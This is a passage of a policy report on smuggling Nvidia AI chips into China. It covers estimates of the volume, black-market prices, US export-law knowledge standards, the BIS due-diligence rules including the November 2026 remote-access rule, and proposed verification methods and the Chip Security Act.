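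CNAS has also raised its estimates sharply. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. It gave a concerted effort an even chance of smuggling more than 12,500 in 2024. CNAS's later median estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number.

Campaigners tend to quote the median estimate without the range. For example, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 but omits that the true number could be several times larger or smaller.

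### Evidence from trade records

Customs data can be used to check the estimates without counting vendors. Smugglers had good reason to hide shipments to China from Malaysian authorities, but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

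If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would come to about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch's list of cases, so a fifth to a quarter of the median estimate would have moved through one country. The inference is shaky, because some of the servers may contain no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they record goods in transit. But the gap is more consistent with the median estimate than with a trade of a few thousand chips.

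C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in government records. It argues that its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it examined only six months of records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in them.

### What smuggled chips cost

Prices show how much a smuggler stands to gain, but the evidence for 2024 conflicts. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones and arrived within weeks, which would mean the controls were barely an obstacle. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal on its list, about 2,000 chips that would have cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million.

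Price data are better for servers with eight B300s, a Blackwell chip that came out in September 2025. Four industry sources told Reuters that the Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). By June it was above 8 million (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). In November, vendors in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

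| Date | Price in China | US price | Markup | Chance of the maximum fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $589,000 | $500,000 | 18% | 9% |
| April 2026 | about $1.0 million | $550,000 | 86% | 43% |
| June 2026 | about $1.1 million | about $550,000 | 100% | 50% |
| November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | about $570,000–$680,000 | 400–500% | over 100% |

The last column assumes a fine of twice the purchase price and a smuggler who can pay it. It also treats the whole markup as profit, although brokers and shippers take a share. At November's prices, a smuggler certain to pay that fine would still make a profit. If BIS based the fine on the resale price instead, about a 40% chance of being fined would be enough to cancel the expected profit.

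In the first row, the markup was 18%, so a 10% chance of paying the maximum penalty should have deterred smugglers, but they carried on. Presumably they thought the chance was lower, or expected to have little that the government could take. Epoch's 25% detection rate is consistent with this because it measures how much smuggling is eventually discovered, not how often smugglers are penalized.

The November figure is the top of the asking range, so buyers may have paid less. It is not a complete outlier, though, since indictments in Taiwan concern B300 servers worth $4 million to $5 million each (Morales, 2026, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*). Taiwanese authorities caught 56 servers, but 74 others reached China.

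The price increase was probably due partly to enforcement and partly to growing demand. Sources told Pan and colleagues that prices rose sharply after US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March. But demand was growing too. Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) rose from 5% to 32% in a year, and doubts over whether licensed H200s would arrive pushed buyers towards B300s. Older hardware also became more expensive, with the price of servers containing A100s, a chip from 2020, tripling to as much as $82,000. A shortage caused by enforcement and a surge in demand would both produce this pattern.

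Pan and colleagues report that some companies were priced out of the market and were looking at renting servers instead. But the same price rise makes each server more profitable for anyone who can still smuggle it in.

November's remote-access rule may have widened the gap between prices inside and outside China. After BIS announced it, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). So smugglers have more chips to buy outside China just as the price inside is at its highest. One Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, so some chips that enter China may leave again.

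### What Nvidia has said

For years Nvidia denied that many chips were being smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion". In April 2026 Nvidia told Reuters that diversion was "a recipe for failure", because large AI systems are complex and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. In October, after a security firm traced 32 B300s to the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

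Jensen Huang changed that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He acknowledged publicly for the first time that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). But Huang also testified that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia's inspectors later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of its boxes. None of this proves diversion, but it is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that there was no evidence.

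Huang's testimony establishes that smuggling happens but not how much, because he gave no number. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

Nvidia's earlier phrase "a drop in the bucket" is a fair description of 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is roughly how smuggling would look from Nvidia's side, but not of a third of China's. Its point about servicing also has some merit. A smuggled server that breaks down may stay broken, so 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents may be worth less than the same number bought legally. Buyers in China evidently still think they are worth having, since they pay several times the US price.

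The best argument for doubting the estimates is that so little smuggling has been proved. Epoch AI attributes only one of the chip counts on its list to a plea deal, the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, which amount to 0.3% of its median estimate.

### How much would have to be stopped?

The prosecuted cases on Epoch's list, including the one in Singapore, total about 160,000 H100-equivalents if every chip in them reached China. That is about a quarter of the median estimate. Without the Super Micro case, the total falls to about 3% of that estimate. Prosecutors have since brought more charges, but EarthMade's $300 million of servers would add only about 8,500 chips, assuming each server held eight chips and cost the same as the 27 servers whose price is known.

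Epoch assumed a detection rate of about 25% to get its total, so that quarter is not a finding about how well enforcement works. Only the vendor model separately supports the figure, and that model is even less certain.

How much stopping the trade would matter depends on what else China has. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. On that basis:

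| Total smuggled | Share of China's computing power | Loss to China if half had been stopped | Loss if 90% had been stopped | Share covered by prosecuted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 10% | 18% | 55% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 18% | 32% | 24% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 29% | 51% | 10% |

Using the median estimate, stopping one in ten smuggled chips would have reduced China's computing power by less than 4%, perhaps a barely noticeable loss. Stopping half would have reduced it by about 18%. These are upper limits, because Chinese companies would have replaced some of the lost chips by renting computing power abroad or buying from Huawei.

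If the list of known cases is representative, a few very large buyers account for most of the volume, so a measure could stop half the chips without catching most smugglers. Checks on orders of 1,000 servers would then do more than pursuing shops in Shenzhen with a few dozen cards. But large schemes are easier to notice, so small sellers may account for more of the total than the list suggests.

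## What must sellers check today, and what counts as knowing?

US export law has no general rule requiring sellers to find out where their chips end up. It forbids certain shipments, and whether a sale breaks the law often depends on what the seller knew. Sellers do due diligence on their buyers largely to avoid breaking the law. BIS added stricter rules for chip factories in January 2025 and, in November 2026, for exports to five countries and to data centres with Chinese customers.

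### What the EAR mean by "knowledge"

Under part 772 of the EAR, a seller can "know" that its servers are going to China even if the buyer never says so. The definition of "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The government can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning others.

If the seller in the Zheng case had shipped the servers despite the odd email list, prosecutors could have called that conscious disregard. A sales manager who told staff never to ask where servers would be installed would be avoiding the facts.

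The rules are less clear about sellers who are merely careless. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes "reason to know", which could cover anyone who should have realised, but the rest of the definition concerns what the seller was aware of or deliberately avoided learning. In 2004 BIS proposed, but never adopted, a test based on what a reasonable person would have concluded, along with protection for sellers who followed set steps.

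### Which violations require knowledge

| Conduct | What the government must prove about the seller's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Exporting a controlled chip without a licence to a country that requires one | Nothing, in a civil case |
| Failing to keep records or file required reports | Nothing, in a civil case |
| Supplying chips to a company outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese | Knowledge that the chips were going to such a company |
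| Selling, financing, storing or transporting goods involved in a violation | Knowledge that the violation had happened or was going to happen |
| Any export crime under ECRA | Wilfulness |

The first two rows are examples of strict liability, meaning an honest mistake is no defence. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could impose strict-liability civil penalties for export violations under the law that preceded ECRA.

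Without the requirement in the third row, a Chinese company could order chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS introduced it in November 2023 and restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A seller that never asks who owns its customer may not have the knowledge that triggers the requirement.

The fourth row also covers companies other than sellers. A shipping company that repacks servers for China, or a bank that finances them, can break the law if it knows the servers are being smuggled.

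Strict liability gets complicated when a buyer has deceived the seller. Suppose a seller ships servers to a buyer in Japan, an export that needs no licence, and the buyer sends them on to China. If the servers were bound for China from the start, BIS could argue that the seller exported them to China without a licence, even if the seller believed they would stay in Japan. If the buyer changed its plans only after delivery, it is much harder to hold the seller liable for the illegal reexport.

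Criminal cases, unlike civil ones, require proof that the seller acted wilfully, meaning that it knew its conduct was unlawful, even if it could not name the rule it was breaking. The Supreme Court gave "wilfully" this meaning in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about gun sales, and lower courts have applied it to exports. So a seller that knowingly shipped B200s to Shanghai but honestly and mistakenly believed the chips needed no licence would have committed a civil violation but not a crime. Prosecutors must also prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in a civil case BIS only has to show that a violation is more likely than not.

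### Why it can pay not to ask

The rules, then, let BIS fine many sellers without proving what they knew. But BIS is reportedly reluctant to do so without evidence of "positive" knowledge, the narrowest kind, according to Grunewald's *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025).

BIS sometimes fines companies that did not think they were breaking the law. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei after misreading a rule about foreign-made goods. But Seagate knew its customer was Huawei, so the case is a poor guide to how BIS would treat a server maker that believed a false certificate.

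Caution about fining sellers is understandable. Fining a company that made reasonable checks but was fooled by a forgery would seem harsh, and the company might contest the fine. Evidence from abroad is also scarce. Grunewald notes that in June 2025 a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

This gives sellers a reason not to ask questions. Suppose two companies each receive a $30 million order on which they would make $3 million. The first asks where the servers will be installed, gets an implausible answer and turns the order down, losing the $3 million. The second ships without asking and makes the $3 million. If its servers turn up in China, BIS will find no worrying answers in the second company's files, so the company will have a fairly good defence.

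The rule on wilful avoidance exists to prevent this, but somebody has to prove the avoidance. An email telling staff not to ask questions would prove it, but a sales form with no box for the installation address probably would not. The difficulty of proof matters less for a large server maker, which could lose its supply of Nvidia chips over a scandal, than for a small distributor that needs the sale.

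### What BIS tells sellers to look for

BIS tries to narrow the gap with its "know your customer" guidance, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR. It asks sellers to look for red flags, which are signs that a transaction may end in diversion. A seller that sees one must make inquiries and then reconsider everything it has learned. If it is still worried, it should either drop the deal or give BIS the facts, usually by applying for a licence. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by discouraging customers from mentioning the final destination.

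Without a red flag, however, sellers may generally take customers at their word, unless a specific rule requires them to check.

The general list of red flags long predates AI chips. One red flag is a product that does not fit the buyer's business. BIS's example is a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers, and a company called Janford Realtor ordering AI servers is similar. Others include a buyer who declines routine installation and maintenance, a buyer who offers cash for a purchase large enough to normally involve credit, and a shipping company listed as the final destination.

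In May 2025 BIS published a separate list for AI chips, in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It covers, among other things:

- a customer that had never bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began;
- an end user whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, the seller cannot establish;
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers.

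The October 2022 test will flag plenty of innocent companies, because many firms that buy AI chips today did not exist before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the test is easy to apply, since company registers usually give a date of incorporation. It also makes it harder for sellers to plead ignorance, because a seller that has read the list cannot easily claim that a five-month-old customer with no address seemed normal.

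#### An invented order

Suppose a reseller in Osaka, registered five months ago, asks an American server maker for 60 servers, each with eight B200s, for $30 million in total. The reseller says the end user is a start-up that analyses medical scans, but would rather not name the company. It will pay in full in advance, does not want installation or a support contract, and asks for delivery to a shipping company's warehouse near the port.

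Exporters generally need no licence to send AI chips to Japan, a close US ally. So whether this sale is legal depends mostly on what the seller knows about where the servers will go next.

| What the seller sees | What it should ask | An answer that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A five-month-old company with no record of buying AI chips | Who owns the reseller, and who owns the owners? | Register entries that lead to named people or a parent company with a known headquarters |
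| An unnamed end user | Who will use the servers, and for what? | A contract with the start-up, confirmed through contact details that the seller found for itself |
| A $30 million order for a small start-up | Where did the money come from? | Accounts, or a letter from an investor or lender |
| Delivery to a warehouse by the port | Where will the servers run? | A data centre operator's confirmation that it has reserved enough power |
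| No installation or support | Who will install and repair them? | The name of a contractor that confirms the job |

The power question is especially useful because the seller can check the answer with arithmetic. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so 60 of them need roughly 850 kilowatts before cooling. If the reseller names a data centre and its operator tells the seller that the start-up has booked 200 kilowatts, that would run only 14 of the 60 servers.

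At this point the seller must stop, because it has a specific fact that does not fit the order, and a signed certificate that the servers will stay in Japan does not explain it. The reseller might have a good explanation, such as a second site, which the seller can also check. Otherwise the seller should refuse the order or apply to BIS for a licence and disclose what it has found. Selling only 14 servers would resolve the mismatch in numbers but would not explain why the reseller wanted the other 46. If the reseller returns a month later with a different start-up, as English allegedly tried to do in the Zheng case, the seller should take the first one into account.

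If every answer checks out, the seller may ship. It should keep its records, normally for five years, because they are its best evidence if the servers go missing. The seller could still have been deceived, as Super Micro's auditors allegedly were by the replica servers.

Ignoring a red flag is not in itself a violation. A seller that ships without asking anything has broken no law if the start-up turns out to be real. The guidance matters if the chips are smuggled, because the seller's failure to ask is then evidence of knowledge.

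### Chips that count as restricted until proved otherwise

Unlike a server maker, a contract manufacturer may know exactly what it is making but not what the chip is for or how fast the finished product will be. TSMC's production of dies for Sophgo is an example.

BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule presumes that any processor or other logic chip that a foundry (a contract chip manufacturer) makes with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a restricted data-centre processor. This covers every leading AI chip. The foundry needs a licence wherever a restricted processor would need one, unless it can overcome the presumption.

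It can do so by showing that a trustworthy company designed the chip. BIS has a list of approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and others can qualify as "authorized" designers if they meet certain conditions. For an initial period, designers headquartered in Taiwan and many US-allied countries qualify without applying. That period was due to end on 13 April 2026, but BIS (2026) has extended it by at least eight months.

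The presumption also no longer applies if the foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packaging means enclosing the die and connecting it to other components, which some foundries do themselves. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the processor in an iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without the fast memory that AI accelerators use.

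The presumption makes the foundry, rather than BIS, prove whether chips needed a licence. Suppose BIS suspects that a foundry has made AI chips for a front company. Ordinarily BIS would have to show that the chips were fast enough to need a licence, which would be hard if they were already inside servers in China. The foundry could reply that its customer had described them as processors for something else, and if neither side could prove its point, the foundry would win. Under the presumption, BIS has to show only that the foundry used an advanced process and shipped without a licence. The foundry must then show that the chips' designer was approved or provide a valid transistor count, or it loses.

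What the foundry knew hardly matters, so it gains nothing by not asking. It needs the evidence before it ships. The weakness is that it may have to rely on other companies for some of that evidence, and a dishonest designer may lie about who it is.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS introduced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the broadest change to these duties so far. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while BIS collects comments and decides whether to amend it.

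#### Five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand come up in most of the smuggling prosecutions.

This part of the rule applies regardless of what the exporter knows. In 2024 an American company could ship servers to Kuala Lumpur without a licence, and if they went on to China, its liability would depend on what it had known. Today the same shipment without a licence is a violation as soon as it leaves, even if the buyer is honest. The exporter also has to describe the buyer to BIS, so officials can look into the buyer before the servers leave the United States.

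The requirement does not apply if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The seller must report these transactions, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption means that Microsoft and Amazon do not have to apply for a licence each time they expand a data centre in Malaysia. But smugglers have allegedly used American front companies before, and a small California firm with a new Malaysian branch might try to claim the exemption. BIS would have to spot that firm in the sellers' reports.

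#### Data centres with Chinese customers

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network fell outside the EAR. The new rule mostly keeps that position and controls the movement of the chips instead. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

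"Large" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. That takes about 760 H200s (95 eight-chip servers) or 330 B200s (42 servers). The 60 servers in the invented Osaka order would total about 17 million, so the seller would also have to consider whether a Chinese company was going to rent them, even if they never left Japan.

Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together chips in "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and workloads as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between two connected buildings. The rule does not seem to add together chips in unconnected data centres, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them crossing the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model across them, because training needs fast links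 between chips, but it could run finished models for its customers.

If a data centre takes on Chinese customers later, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if that company had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Because this control depends on what a seller knows, it could have given sellers a reason not to ask. BIS therefore requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them. Under the older guidance, a seller could generally take a customer's word unless something looked wrong. How much more sellers must do now depends on what BIS will accept as robust. A seller could fairly easily check who owns a data centre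 operator, but might have no way to check the operator's customers, who may not have signed up yet.

The control also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. A company such as ByteDance runs recommender systems and trains large AI models, and can use the same chips for both. After delivering the chips, a seller would have trouble telling which the company was using them for.

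#### Fewer ways out for foundries

Finally, the rule makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome for certain designers. According to Morrison Foerster, the options still open to a designer depend on where it or its ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places where AI chips require a licence, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. Before the change, a Chinese company could have set up a design firm in Singapore and tried to overcome the presumption with an approved packager's transistor count. The change, like the original presumption, applies regardless of what the foundry knew.

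#### Objections from industry

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment formally, so the early criticism comes mainly from their lawyers and the trade press. Morrison Foerster says its clients should consider contesting the computing threshold and the way BIS adds data centres together. The firm also objects to the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments that served Chinese customers remotely were lawful, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators who built data centres in reliance on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious interest in that argument.

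Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in *US Closes 'Fast Track' for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (in Korean), reports concern in South Korea that the foundry changes will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies. These companies had used the approved-packager route to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. An honest designer in Singapore may now have to wait for a licence because the route was open to abuse.

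The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Some of these deals may go ahead once the operators have licences, so the total may overstate the business lost. It is also a poor measure of harm to legitimate trade, because the rule was meant to stop large rentals to Chinese companies.

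## Would stricter checking duties stop diversion?

BIS's November rule requires "robust due diligence" but doesn't specify which checks a seller must make. No one routinely confirms after delivery that chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Proposals for stricter duties mostly try to fill one of these gaps. CNAS's 2023 paper, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, recommended stronger checks by exporters, a registry of chips and an inspection programme in Southeast Asia. Their 2025 paper also backed technical checks on a chip's location.

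### Fixed checks on buyers

At present, skipping a check matters mainly as evidence of what the seller knew. A fixed minimum set of checks would make it a violation to ship without completing them, even if the servers were never diverted. BIS might, for instance, require sellers to trace the buyer's ownership to named people and to get a data centre operator's confirmation that it has enough power for the servers.

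A duty to check buyers would remove most of the benefit of not asking. Suppose a seller stands to make $3 million on a $30 million order. If the fine for an unchecked sale were the legal maximum of $60 million, a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the expected profit. BIS would probably fine much less for a missing document, and a $6 million fine would need a 50% chance to have the same effect. But BIS could discover the offence by reading the seller's files in California, without any evidence from Malaysia.

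Better checks would also catch some buyers who lie. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. One is a tougher check on buyers, using software that searches company filings for hidden links to restricted firms. They rate its effectiveness as medium because it can expose a front company before the sale but cannot track the chips afterwards.

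A patient smuggler can prepare for a fixed list of checks by registering a company two years ahead, renting some space in a data centre and paying someone there to confirm the rest. These preparations cost money and involve more people who might talk, so the list would still deter opportunists. But the list would work badly if sellers treated a completed form as permission to ignore everything else, so the existing duty to resolve red flags would have to stay.

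Someone would also have to verify the exporters' checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient. In the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly steered an audit towards a friendly reviewer.

### How customer checks have worked elsewhere

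Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested customer checks for *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, in about 180 countries. Under international standards, such firms should have identified their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for adequate proof of identity, and in 22% it asked for none.

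Firms in well-known tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The havens had been under strong international pressure to enforce the standards, so enforcement may well explain the difference. For chip sellers, this suggests that a list of required checks would achieve little unless BIS audited them.

Banks' anti-money-laundering checks also have a poor record by one measure. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably about 0.2%. That figure leaves out criminals whom the checks discouraged from using a bank. A suspicious transfer among millions is also harder to spot than a suspicious order for 500 servers.

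The closest comparison is the supply of Western electronics to Russia, which the United States and its allies restricted after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova and colleagues (2024), of the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute and a working group on sanctions, found that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", such as the electronics found in its missiles and drones, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only about 10% less than before the sanctions. Much of the trade went through intermediaries in third countries.

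Most sellers then had roughly the duties that chip sellers had before November 2026, so the Russian case shows weak checks failing and doesn't test strict ones. Many of the components in that case cost a few dollars and pass through distributors in huge numbers. An AI server should be easier to track because it is expensive and needs a lot of electricity.

### Notices of resale and a chip registry

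Nvidia and the server makers may never learn who bought their chips from a reseller. A duty to notify BIS of every sale and resale would reveal those buyers' names, and a registry would store them.

The chip designer would enter each chip's serial number in the registry. The server maker, distributor and reseller would each record the next owner, and the last of them would record the data centre. BIS could then look for oddities, such as a small Thai data centre with 5,000 registered servers, or two companies that both claim the same chip.

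A reseller can still lie when it registers servers, for example by reporting that they are in Kuala Lumpur when they are on their way to Shenzhen. The entry is still useful because it gives inspectors an address to visit and prosecutors a false statement to use in court. But the risk of inspection or prosecution may not deter a foreign reseller with no assets that authorities can seize.

The structure of the market makes enforcement a little easier. Avellar and Grunewald note that AI chips pass through only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and then through many small resellers around the world. BIS would struggle to police every reseller, but it could require the distributors to cut off resellers that stopped filing reports.

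A registry could also mislead inspectors who checked only its entries. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began using more kinds of information about each country. BIS would similarly need to compare the registry with customs data, tips and Chinese sales listings.

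### Inspections after delivery

Avellar and Grunewald rate their ten methods as follows:

| Method | How it works | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follow a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Visit the data centre and check serial numbers | High | Expensive; replicas |
| Fixed cameras | Watch the servers remotely | Medium | AI-generated video |
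| Directed video tour | Staff carry a camera where an auditor tells them to | Medium | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random returns | Owners send selected chips to a US embassy or consulate | High | Needs a registry and trained embassy staff |
| Delay measurement | Time a chip's replies to a server in a known place | High | Works only once chips are running |
| Enhanced buyer checks | Search public records for hidden ownership | Medium | Nothing after the sale |
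| Audits of buyer checks | Independent auditors review the seller's work | Medium | No accredited auditors yet |
| Business cross-check | Compare the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | A plausible cover story |
| Cloud capacity audit | Check how much computing power each cloud customer gets | Medium | Needs access to the cloud company |

Random returns and delay measurement are classed as novel, meaning nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls, so their high ratings are based on reasoning rather than a record of catching smugglers.

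The replica servers were used at an on-site inspection, where one defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment runs. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it, because a replica with a copied label would fail.

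Inspectors need not test every chip. If a fraction f of a large stock is missing and they pick n chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If half of an owner's chips are missing, checking five at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If 10% are missing, a 90% chance takes 22 checks, and if 1% are missing, it takes about 230. A small sample is therefore enough to catch a front company that has sent most of its servers to China, but not a real data centre that sells a few on the side. These figures hold only if the inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner cannot prepare for their choice.

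Random returns work on the same principle but don't require a visit. BIS would name some serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The burden on honest owners looks modest, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, a US supercomputing centre with 1,056 of these GPUs replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

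The deadline may be too generous. Hong Kong is about three hours by air from Bangkok, so a smuggler could fly a chip back to Thailand and hand it to a courier there. Doing this would be fairly easy with one chip but hard with 22, especially if they were already running in a Chinese customer's data centre.

All this takes staff, and the administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap between the bureau's resources and its workload. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a cheaper method had revealed a problem.

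### Finding a chip by the speed of its replies

The cheapest method that works continuously relies on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres, so it could be in a data centre across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

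Real networks are slower, because signals take indirect routes and wait in queues. If BIS allowed 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms, a well-connected chip in Shenzhen could pass as one in Johor. Smugglers could lease unused fibre for a faster connection. They could also delay replies to conceal a chip's location, though a slow reply would never prove that the chip was near Singapore. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the measurements. Placing many landmarks close to high-risk data centres would allow a tighter limit and make one compromised landmark less important.

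Location checks would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper figure is roughly the US price of 25 eight-chip B300 servers. Researchers have got a basic version working on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such checks.

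A chip in a box cannot reply, so the method misses diversion in transit until the seller notices that the chip never came online. A missing reply is probably the most useful sign of smuggling, but it helps only if somebody has to act on it, because honest operators also unplug servers, have network faults and keep some machines off the internet.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would write some of these ideas into law. Its lead sponsors in the House are Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version.

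In June 2026 Huizenga offered a detailed text as an amendment to the House defence bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to:

1. start assessing possible security mechanisms, and their costs, as soon as the bill became law;
2. tell Congress within 210 days which ones it planned to propose;
3. propose regulations within 270 days and take public comments;
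4. issue a final rule within a year, requiring a mechanism for data-centre AI chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad;
5. assess possible improvements within two years, and again in each of the next three.

If a law with these deadlines took effect on 31 December 2026, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027. If smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, smugglers would move another 480,000 H100-equivalents during 2027, but November's licensing rule may already have reduced the flow.

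The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. It could be:

- a periodic audit or inventory at the end user's site;
- a periodic statement by a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for;
- a location check through a landmark server;
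- anything else that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

Commerce could apparently rely on inspections alone, even though the bill is known as a chip-tracking law. It could also vary the requirements by region and company. For example, Microsoft might certify its own data centres, while a new Malaysian operator might have to use location checks.

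Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a registry of each chip's location and current end user, and it could demand this information from anyone in the supply chain. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Breaking any of these rules would violate ECRA and carry its penalties.

The act would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip remotely), physical changes to hardware, or anything that meaningfully weakened cybersecurity. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive them to protect US competitiveness, but only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and finding that its other powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign rivals.

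#### How the bill has changed

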